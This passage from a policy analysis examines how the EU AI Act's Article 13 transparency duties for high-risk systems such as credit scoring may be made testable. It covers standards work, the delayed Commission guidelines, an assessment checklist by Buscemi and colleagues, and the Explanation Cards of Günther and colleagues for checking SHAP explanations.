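The transparency standard is not specific to any sector, so it probably will not specify what a bank should be able to tell a refused borrower. The international standard ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology* (2025), is also general, providing a taxonomy for organisations of any type. European standards bodies completed a formal vote on it in August 2025. A shared vocabulary helps banks compare manuals, but it does not establish how much information a provider needs to give.

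Outsiders find it hard to follow this work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for its draft on human oversight, which is a lot for a claimants' group that wants to comment. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the EU's institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised a similar objection in 2021, and the decision to give the most delayed drafts to a small group makes it more pressing.

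#### The Commission's guidelines

Article 96 of the adopted Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published them. The draft guidelines from May cover which systems are high-risk, but not how transparent those systems must be. A provider designing a scoring product can therefore be fairly sure that the rules will apply to it, but does not yet know whether the product must show which facts lowered a score.

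Banks welcomed the delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that legislators only gained time and left the excessive demands on these systems in place. That criticism may be fair for the Act as a whole, but it is weak for transparency. Article 13 requires a good manual and an honest description of any ability the system has to explain its output, which add up to a small share of the development cost. Companies have better reason to complain about uncertainty over what the authorities will accept.

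### Turning Article 13 into checks

Researchers have begun to write the missing tests themselves. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the law's requirements down into checks an assessor can carry out. These are either controls, which cover documents and procedures, or tests of how the system behaves. For transparency, the paper proposes two tests and six controls.

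The first test is whether the system explains its outputs understandably, using a recognised method such as feature attribution. The second is whether visual tools highlight the relevant parts of the input, which makes sense for an X-ray but little sense for a loan application. The controls are standard documentation of the model, a description of the data, notices that people are dealing with AI, statements of the system's limits, information about known risks, and plain language.

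The list of checks by Buscemi and colleagues gives assessors something definite to work through, but some of the checks do not match Article 13. Notices to people dealing with AI fall mainly under Article 50. The first test assumes that a high-risk system must explain individual outputs, which the Act does not clearly require. It also seems a provider could pass by installing a popular explanation tool, even if the tool's answers were meaningless. Buscemi and colleagues present the list as a reference that can develop along with the standards, not as a definitive reading of the law. They tested it on software that detects cyberattacks on Scania vehicles, so nobody has yet shown how well it works for credit or benefits.

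The Explanation Cards proposed by Günther and colleagues come closer to testing whether an explanation is any good. Besides the card for refused borrowers, they designed one for doctors who want to check a model's estimate of a patient's risk. The doctor sees SHAP scores for similar patients, which may suggest that the risk rises with age. To check this, a program changes only each patient's age and records how the model's prediction changes. The card shows the highest and lowest results as two lines. The doctor can rely on the pattern if the lines are close together, but if they are far apart, the doctor can learn little from the SHAP scores about how age affects the prediction.

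The same check would work for income or debt in a credit model. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply such cards under Article 13, and that deployers could use them to write the explanations they must give under Article 86. Software can fill in the text from templates, so the extra cost per applicant should be small once the provider has done the analysis. A transparency standard could also require providers to run the check on past applications and state in the manual how often their explanations failed it. A bank could then compare failure rates before choosing a scoring product.
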